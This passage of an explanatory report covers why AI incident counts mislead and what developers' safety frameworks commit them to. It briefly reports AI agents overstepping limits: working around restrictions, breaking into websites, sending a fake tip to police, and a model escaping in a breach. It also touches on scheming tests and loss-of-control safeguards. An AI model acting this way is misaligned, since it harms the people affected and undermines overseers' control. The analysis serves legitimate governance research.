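The right unit depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know how many distinct weaknesses to fix should count the 20 visa forms as one, while the State Department, which had to deal with each form, would count 20. Comparing totals in different units is misleading, and it is easy to do by accident. Globaïa's *Real-world incident record*, an online collection of AI harms, lists over 14,000 entries in the OECD monitor next to over 5,000 in the AI Incident Database and over 1,700 in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached only 1828 by mid-November 2026, so the 5,000 are almost certainly news reports and other documents. MIT's repository is a catalogue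 of possible risks, so its 1,700 entries probably aren't events.

### What reaches the news

Both large databases depend mainly on journalists. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. Atherton called all the reporting worldwide "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI, though he still considers news one of the best public sources.

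If journalists pay more attention to AI, the number of incidents added to a database each year can rise even when the number of harmful events stays the same. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every year, newspapers cover 20% of them in one year and 30% in the next, and volunteers submit everything the newspapers cover. The database's yearly count would rise by 50%, from 200 incidents to 300.

According to the OECD monitor's front page, incidents seem to be getting more coverage, but their share of all AI news has fallen. This suggests that media attention affects incident counts, since at least part of the rise in coverage goes along with a general growth in news about AI. The falling share doesn't prove that AI is becoming safer, because more articles about stock prices and new products would also lower it.

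Media attention also varies by subject. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (*Information Research*, 2025), Ledford tested how well the two databases cover harm to workers. On 1 August 2024, Ledford searched the OECD monitor for US events since January 2023 that listed workers as affected and found 600 incidents, based on 6,744 news reports.

The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search returned about 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for workers on the job.

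The OECD monitor's 600 incidents and Ledford's 57 can't be compared directly as counts of labour harms, because they include different things. Ledford's 57 exclude speculation about the future, but the monitor had marked 35% of its 600 as "future threats", compared with 25% of all its incidents. The monitor also applied its "workers" label to people who build AI systems as well as people whose jobs the systems change. The two searches covered different countries and years.

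The choice of search term also made a large difference. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but they were a small part of the 57. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, but only 11 were about labour, because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. A researcher who relied on one keyword could miss most cases or collect mostly irrelevant ones.

Ledford also found signs that press coverage had skewed the databases towards entertainment. Incidents affecting workers were concentrated in the arts and entertainment, where they involved copyright, personal data and the use of people's likenesses. The Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage, but this is weak evidence of how exposed actors are to AI harm compared with, say, warehouse staff. Ledford concluded that the databases could not support detailed policy on labour risks.

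That conclusion applies to the databases as they were in August 2024, and both have changed since. For example, the OECD has replaced its older classification methods. But a better classifier can't find a case that no newspaper covered. If scheduling software cuts a shop assistant's hours and she complains only to her manager, neither database will record it.

Editors can partly correct for gaps in international press coverage by searching local news. Atherton searched local news in Kosovo and found many cases that few people abroad had heard of. The search probably made the record more complete, but it also made Kosovo look more prone to AI incidents than countries whose local press nobody has searched.

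### When editors add an event

The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026. That looks like a 37% rise between two periods of equal length.

In the earlier batch, 62 of the 108 entries have incident dates within the same three months, compared with no more than 67 of the 148 in the later batch. Nearly all of the apparent increase could therefore come from older events that editors added later. Besides the Kosovo material, Atherton points to clusters of self-driving vehicle incidents and previously reported chatbot harms.

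The corrected figures don't show a reliable trend either. Several notable events involving AI agents happened or received more coverage in late July, but the editors processed them after the batch closed at Incident 1618, so they will appear in the next roundup. Anyone who used the May–July batch to judge how bad July was for AI agents would miss them.

The roundups on the AI Incident Database's blog cover periods of different lengths. One describes over sixty new incidents in June and July 2025, and the next has 101 over three months. The monthly average therefore rose only from a little over 30 to about 34.

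Annual totals can also differ between sources that use the same database. In January 2026, the research team at Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, according to Voice&Data. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives 362 for the same year.

Late additions could easily explain the difference of 16 without an error by either side. Incident 1328 concerns a scam from 3 January 2026, so editors must have added it after the end of 2025. If they assign numbers in order, they added the next 33 entries after that, and 17 of them are dated 2025. This doesn't prove that Cybernews missed those 17, since the exact day of its count isn't known and editors can merge or redate entries.

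The 2025 total has almost certainly grown since the AI Index took its figure. At least 37 of the entries added from May to July 2026 are for incidents dated 2025. If the AI Index took its figure before May and counted by event date, the total would have been around 400 by August.

Comparing years is difficult because editors can add incidents to a past year after its count has been published. The security consultancy RockCyber reports that the 2025 edition of the AI Index listed 233 incidents for 2024. The 2026 edition also gives 233, although editors had added at least seven more events from 2024 by the start of February 2026. The newer edition seems to have kept the old figure.

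Comparing 233 for 2024 with 362 for 2025 may be fairer, because both are early counts that have had a similar amount of time to collect late entries. Comparing an up-to-date figure for 2024 with an early figure for 2025 would make growth look too small. The safest method is to save a copy of the database at the same point each year and to say when the copy was made.

Some dates are wrong. The OECD monitor listed a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI under 2 December 2026 before that date had arrived. Perhaps the software swapped the day and the month, and the correct date is 12 February. One such error hardly matters in a list of about 19,000, but the two wrong dates for the German wiki would place the episode in years when the models involved did not exist.

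### Counts by product

Cybernews also counted the AI products named in the 2025 incidents. ChatGPT was named in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. In most incidents, no system was named.

ChatGPT has a very large number of users, so its high incident count doesn't necessarily mean it is more dangerous than other products. In an article on why ChatGPT keeps appearing in these figures, CIOL argues that tools with limited reach generate fewer reports, while widely used ones attract both misuse and monitoring. That explains why ChatGPT's count is high, but not which product causes more incidents for a given amount of use.

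Ranking products by incidents per user could change their order completely. A product with 11 incidents has a higher rate than ChatGPT, which has 35, if it has less than about 31% (11/35) as many users. The table scales each count to a user base the size of ChatGPT's.

| Number of users compared with ChatGPT | Incidents in 2025 | Incidents per ChatGPT-sized user base |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (ChatGPT itself) | 35 | 35 |
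| One half | 11 | 22 |
| 31% | 11 | 35 |
| One tenth | 11 | 110 |
| One twentieth | 11 | 220 |

Grok, Claude and Gemini have the same incident count but different numbers of users, so they would not be tied on incidents per user. One of them could have a lower rate than ChatGPT while another had a rate several times higher. A per-user rate would still count a person who asks one question a week the same as someone who runs a coding agent all day.

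Counting incidents by product also gives very different cases equal weight. According to TechRound, ChatGPT's 35 cases range from a copyright dispute over song lyrics in a German court to reports about mental health. The database includes the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that the chatbot encouraged him, and the case is listed because of the reported link.

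Some entries exist because someone deliberately tested a product for failures. In one, an IT professional tested a companion chatbot called Nomi and found that sustained prompting could get it to produce instructions for murder. Products that many people test will collect more such entries than equally flawed products that nobody tests.

The missing names are an even bigger problem. ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini together account for at most 68 of the 346 incidents, or about 20% (fewer if any incident names two of them). If a single voice or video generator were behind a quarter of the other 278, it would have about 70 incidents, twice as many as ChatGPT, but would not appear in the ranking.

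Incident counts are hard to compare between developers partly because the developer is often unknown. Booth reports that this is true of more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Deepfakes, which were involved in 179 of the 346 incidents, are a plausible reason. A person who has a disturbing conversation with ChatGPT knows which product it was, but a woman who hears a copy of her daughter's voice on the phone can't tell which program made it. Atherton gave the example of scams on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta is implicated as the platforms' owner but nobody reports which tools the scammers used.

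So counts by product mostly cover systems that people know they are using. They may help people find examples of what has gone wrong with a particular chatbot, but they are a poor basis for choosing between chatbots and almost useless for comparing chatbots with image, video or voice generators.

### How disclosure changes a developer's record

A developer can also raise its own count by looking for incidents and publishing what it finds. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack in which hackers used its coding assistant, Claude Code. The AI Incident Database lists the attack as Incident 1263 and attributes it to a Chinese state-linked group. It is presumably one of Claude's 11 incidents for 2025, and might well not have been counted if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

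The effect is much stronger for control incidents, because outsiders rarely see them. Suppose two developers each have 100 control incidents in a year, and outsiders notice 5 at each. One developer searches its logs, finds 60 incidents, including those 5, and publishes them all. The other never searches. The public record shows 60 incidents for the first developer and 5 for the second, although the two are equally safe. Even if the second developer had 200 incidents and outsiders noticed 10, its public count would be only one sixth of the first's.

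A low threshold for disclosure increases the difference between developers' incident counts. Under OpenAI's framework, an incident can qualify for publication even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A competitor that published only harmful incidents would have left out most of the cases in OpenAI's first six reports.

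Counts also depend on how a company groups its findings. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour in its October report was a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That behaviour could be counted as one underlying problem, four types of case or a long list of affected websites.

Publishing incidents exposes a company to criticism. Anthropic's October disclosure drew criticism from the Philadelphia police and the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The Force described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The criticism may be fair, but a developer that had never checked its logs would have avoided it. If customers, officials and journalists rank companies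 by how many incidents each has published, they reward the companies that look for incidents least carefully.

Outside researchers can correct some of this, but their attention is uneven too. Days after the wiki episode became public, new data showed that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had affected other sites, but the number of known sites grew because outsiders started searching for traces of that one company's agents. It is unclear from this whether a similar search for another company's agents would find as much.

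A company that publishes many incidents may have searched more thoroughly, or it may have had more incidents because its agents are more capable, its tests riskier or its controls weaker. Readers can't tell which from the count alone, so a long public record isn't necessarily a sign of good behaviour. A developer could make its figures far more useful by publishing how much material it searched, for example "we checked 2 million transcripts from internal tests and found 40 unauthorised submissions". That would give a rate for a known set of transcripts, and another developer could run a comparable search.

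### Attempts at a remedy

The most ambitious international attempt to standardize reporting is the OECD's common reporting framework. Perset and Aranda defined incidents and hazards partly to prepare for it. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the framework includes those definitions and is meant to make reporting consistent and interoperable worldwide, meaning that one country's authorities could read and combine another's reports without converting them.

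A reporting framework like this would help most with definitions and basic facts, if authorities adopted it. If reports recorded the date, location, system and type of harm in the same way, it would be much easier to see that three accounts of a German wiki describe the same event. Shared definitions would also stop readers from mistaking a combined count of incidents and hazards for a count of harmful events.

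A common reporting standard can't supply missing facts. If the victim of a voice-cloning scam doesn't know which tool the scammer used, the field for the developer's name stays empty. Incidents that nobody reports are still missing from the count. A standard also doesn't settle whether 20 visa forms are one incident or 20 unless its rules explicitly cover this. The OECD's monitor already applies a single definition to every article, yet it has produced both duplicate entries and entries that combine separate incidents.

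Applying a shared taxonomy, or common set of categories, to the whole AI Incident Database lets readers compare similar incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* does this. In one edition, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which someone interested in self-driving cars can leave out. RockCyber points out that the database includes harms to rights and reputation as well as safety failures, so a rise in the total doesn't mean that any particular risk has risen.

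The labels themselves can shift, however. The table compares that edition with another from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

| Label | *AI Incident Tracker* | Other edition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone caused the harm intentionally | 51% | About half |
| The incident happened before deployment | 2% | 2% |
| Unacceptable risk under the EU AI Act | 3% | 5% |
| High risk under the EU AI Act | 35% | 26% |

The labels for cause hardly changed, but the share of high-risk incidents differs by 9 percentage points. The mix of incidents may have changed as the database grew. Differences in labelling probably also contributed, since MIT's pilot study found that language models were bad at assigning the EU risk tiers. A comparison over time should use the same version of the labels for every year.

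Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT who helped create the tracker, is working on the "noise" in media reports. He told Booth he is collaborating with the AI Incident Database and a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organisation, on a framework that borrows techniques from disease surveillance. Health agencies also have to work from incomplete and delayed reports, and they can use the usual delay between infection and report to estimate how many recent cases are still missing. The AI Incident Database could do something similar for recent months if its delays were reasonably stable, but a deliberate search such as the one in Kosovo would distort the estimate.

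Epidemiologists also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of about 1,000:

total ≈ (200 × 300) / 60 = 1,000

The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 would be missing from both.

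Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists only works well if being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases break that condition, because a famous case will probably appear in both and an unreported one in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If 120 incidents appeared in both lists instead of 60, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 500. The result would therefore be closer to a minimum than to the true total.

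To calculate the overlap between two databases, researchers have to match their entries, which requires knowing how each database groups reports into incidents. Ledford called for research on how this grouping varies, because it can change how policymakers see a problem. Such a study could take a sample of news reports that appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor and check whether the two databases group them into the same number of incidents. It would show how much of the gap between the two totals comes from grouping reports differently and how much from covering different events.

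News reports of control incidents often lack the facts needed to count them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It identifies three kinds of useful evidence: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. With these, an investigator could check whether the 20 visa forms came from one broken practice page or from several unrelated faults, and wouldn't have to rely on the wording of a press release to decide how to count them. But investigators would see that evidence only if the company kept it and agreed to share it, or if a law required both.

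## What do developers' written safety frameworks commit them to?

The basic promise in a developer's safety framework is that if a model can do a certain harmful thing, the company will put certain safeguards in place before using or releasing it. Published frameworks commit developers fairly firmly to testing their models and less firmly to particular safeguards. Promises to stop development are rarer, and the developer usually judges whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

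### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A listed risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the list in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria. Nearly all the incidents in public databases, such as scams and invented legal citations, would also fall far short of them.

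Each risk has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model reaches Critical is if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.

To classify a model, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose beforehand as warning signs. They test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. Human experts may then investigate further. The final classification is a "holistic judgment" that doesn't depend on any single score.

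OpenAI's framework requires security controls during the development of a model rated High and, if the rating is for weapons or cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

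A rule that adds safeguards as models become more capable gives little protection if the developer underestimates what a model can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped in July. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

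### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate scores. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four dimensions:

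- risk identification, which covers the known dangers a company tracks, how it looks for unknown ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds follow from that;
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and monitoring;
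- risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One that the company never mentions gets 0%, and one that it addresses in part, with few details, gets 25%. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across all twelve companies. The criteria carry different weights within a dimension, but the four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's overall 34% is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49%.

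| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
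| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. At 51%, it is nearly three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long experience. (The 28% for analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, yet G42 scored 90% for its security thresholds and OpenAI only 10%, so a combination of the best answers should beat OpenAI's.)

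A company's total score can hide large differences between areas. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, because it devotes nearly three pages to them and names specific encryption standards. xAI scored 0% on security because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". But xAI also published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best risk model in any of the frameworks.

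The frameworks share several weaknesses. None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that aren't already on its list, and none scored above 10% for this. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

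Protection against loss of control is the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. This weakness looks serious after the control incidents of 2026. Independent checks are also scarce. Seven companies give internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic describes a position similar to a chief risk officer.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic is a third as safe as it should be. Scores are too low for companies that do more than they promise and too high for those that break their promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process would work,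 so a company can earn points for a clear capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they don't, raising a company's score on one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

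Ratings that also consider what companies do can produce a different order, and two of them put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

### How the frameworks compare now

Both leading companies have since changed their rules. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin. It has since published parts of its new approach separately. In September, for example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. OpenAI called its guidelines initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

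The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the texts that SaferAI scored in 2025. DeepSeek had no framework to score.

| Developer | Risks covered | Threshold for the strictest safeguards | Outside review | Duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | At least one outside reviewer at the strictest threshold | None that applies whatever competitors do |
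| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Critical, defined separately for each risk | At OpenAI's discretion | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | One critical level for most risks | None described for safeguards | No clear commitment |
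| Meta | Cyberattacks and large-scale fraud, among others | Critical, if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | None described for safeguards | Stop if safeguards fail at that threshold |
| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | None linked to particular safeguards against misuse | None described for safeguards | "May" temporarily shut a system down |
| DeepSeek | No framework | None | None | None |

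Anthropic's top threshold is unusually specific. Models would meet it if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

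xAI moved in the opposite direction. Stelling and colleagues found that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell a justified revision from a convenient one.

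The frameworks' rules for internal use matter because the best-known control incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or using models themselves. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI with extensive access to sensitive systems, which it expects to apply mainly inside AI companies for now. Meta allows only a small number of experts to access a model at its Critical level.

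None of these companies lets outsiders make the final decision. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it decides a model warrants them and they are available. Anthropic has gone further since April 2026. It says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may now request outside reviews of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives the trust some power to stop the company from picking a friendly reviewer. But none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

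OpenAI's duty to halt appears to be the firmest commitment in the table. It was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework at the time of the pause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and set out the safeguards for its release.

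The framework seems to have made some difference, since OpenAI slowed down. But a halt under this rule lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its own Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar objection to the 2025 text, describing it as clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in effect, because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

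### Standards that depend on competitors

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor is less careful. Suppose another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of risk, provided that it:

- judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
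- publicly acknowledges the change;
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI reasons that another company's model can raise the danger for everyone and limit how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards prevent. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's chatbot, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding them in ChatGPT.

The requirement for a public statement is valuable, because outsiders would at least learn of the change. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. The more dangerous the competitor's model is, the less OpenAI would add to the overall risk by relaxing its own rules, so the first condition is easiest to meet when the world is already in a bad position. And if a competitor blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 60% and still be the more protective of the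 two. (The percentages are invented.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.

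Some protections remain unconditional. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its existing safeguards for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is much wider at the threshold for automated research. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal its models to cause catastrophic harm. It also recommends controls that would stop the developer's own chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic's own plan is mainly to finish ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI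 development, study how its models behave, test its safeguards and publish the results. It could do all of this without reducing risk to the low level it recommends.

Even the plans in Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmaps are public goals that the company will grade itself on, not "hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met one of these goals by launching the planned security projects. That goal was easy to meet, but Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

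Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but wants to prepare for it.

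Critics reply that Anthropic had presented its earlier promise as unconditional. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the move to a conditional policy a "massive" change. The commenter argues that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so directly.

The old policy did allow an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from version 2.2 under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. But the critics are right about the main change. Anthropic used to have to meet its standard unless a competitor's conduct gave it a reason not to, whereas the most demanding standards now bind it only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

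Anthropic's reasoning is most convincing for dangers that one company can't prevent alone, such as a weapon that someone could make with any of several companies' models. It is less convincing for an accident inside Anthropic, such as its agents sabotaging its systems, because the company's own controls would matter a great deal there, whatever OpenAI or xAI was doing. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it says it expects to keep meeting its recommendation on misaligned systems, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

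Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others. Such promises help only if each developer can see what its competitors are doing and trusts them to respond. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for independent bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough.

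### What do all developers have in common?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which is the commitment that developers share most widely. The twelve companies in SaferAI's study had done so. Six other signatories had not published one at the time of the study: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, as well as Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. SaferAI scored the twelve companies between 8% and 34%, so publishing a framework is a very low common standard.

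European and Californian law adds firmer duties. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example of such a document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

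Companies can choose which document they use to meet these legal duties. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for California and as the public summary of its EU framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. So the fines may not apply to promises a company makes only in its voluntary policy.

OpenAI has a legally required framework and a voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. The legally required framework covers manipulation and loss of control as full categories and counts harms starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework. But in its section on safety measures, OpenAI promises only to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI explicitly promises to halt development at the Critical level only in the Preparedness Framework.

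Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor with real access could fill one of the biggest gaps SaferAI found. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

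## How much do developers' safety practices differ?

A company can do more or less than it promises in its safety framework. In practice, developers differ most in what they test before releasing a model. Five of nine leading companies publish tests for dangerous abilities, and the other four publish almost nothing. The companies differ less in how far they let outsiders check that work, because hardly any of them gets a fully independent review. They rank differently again on the safety of their products, where two Chinese companies without a safety framework do better than Meta, which has one.

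Much of this evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the same file of evidence on each company. They graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

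| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
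| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and nobody did well there.

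The letter grades make some small gaps look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is a much larger 0.69 points.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki or Anthropic's break-ins. The grades of the two top companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore can't be used to judge how well either controls its agents.

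### Testing before release

The table shows which dangers each company published tests for when it assessed the flagship model that the institute examined. "Scheming" here means that a model secretly works against its developer's intentions.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception or scheming | Manipulating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
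| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, with deception |
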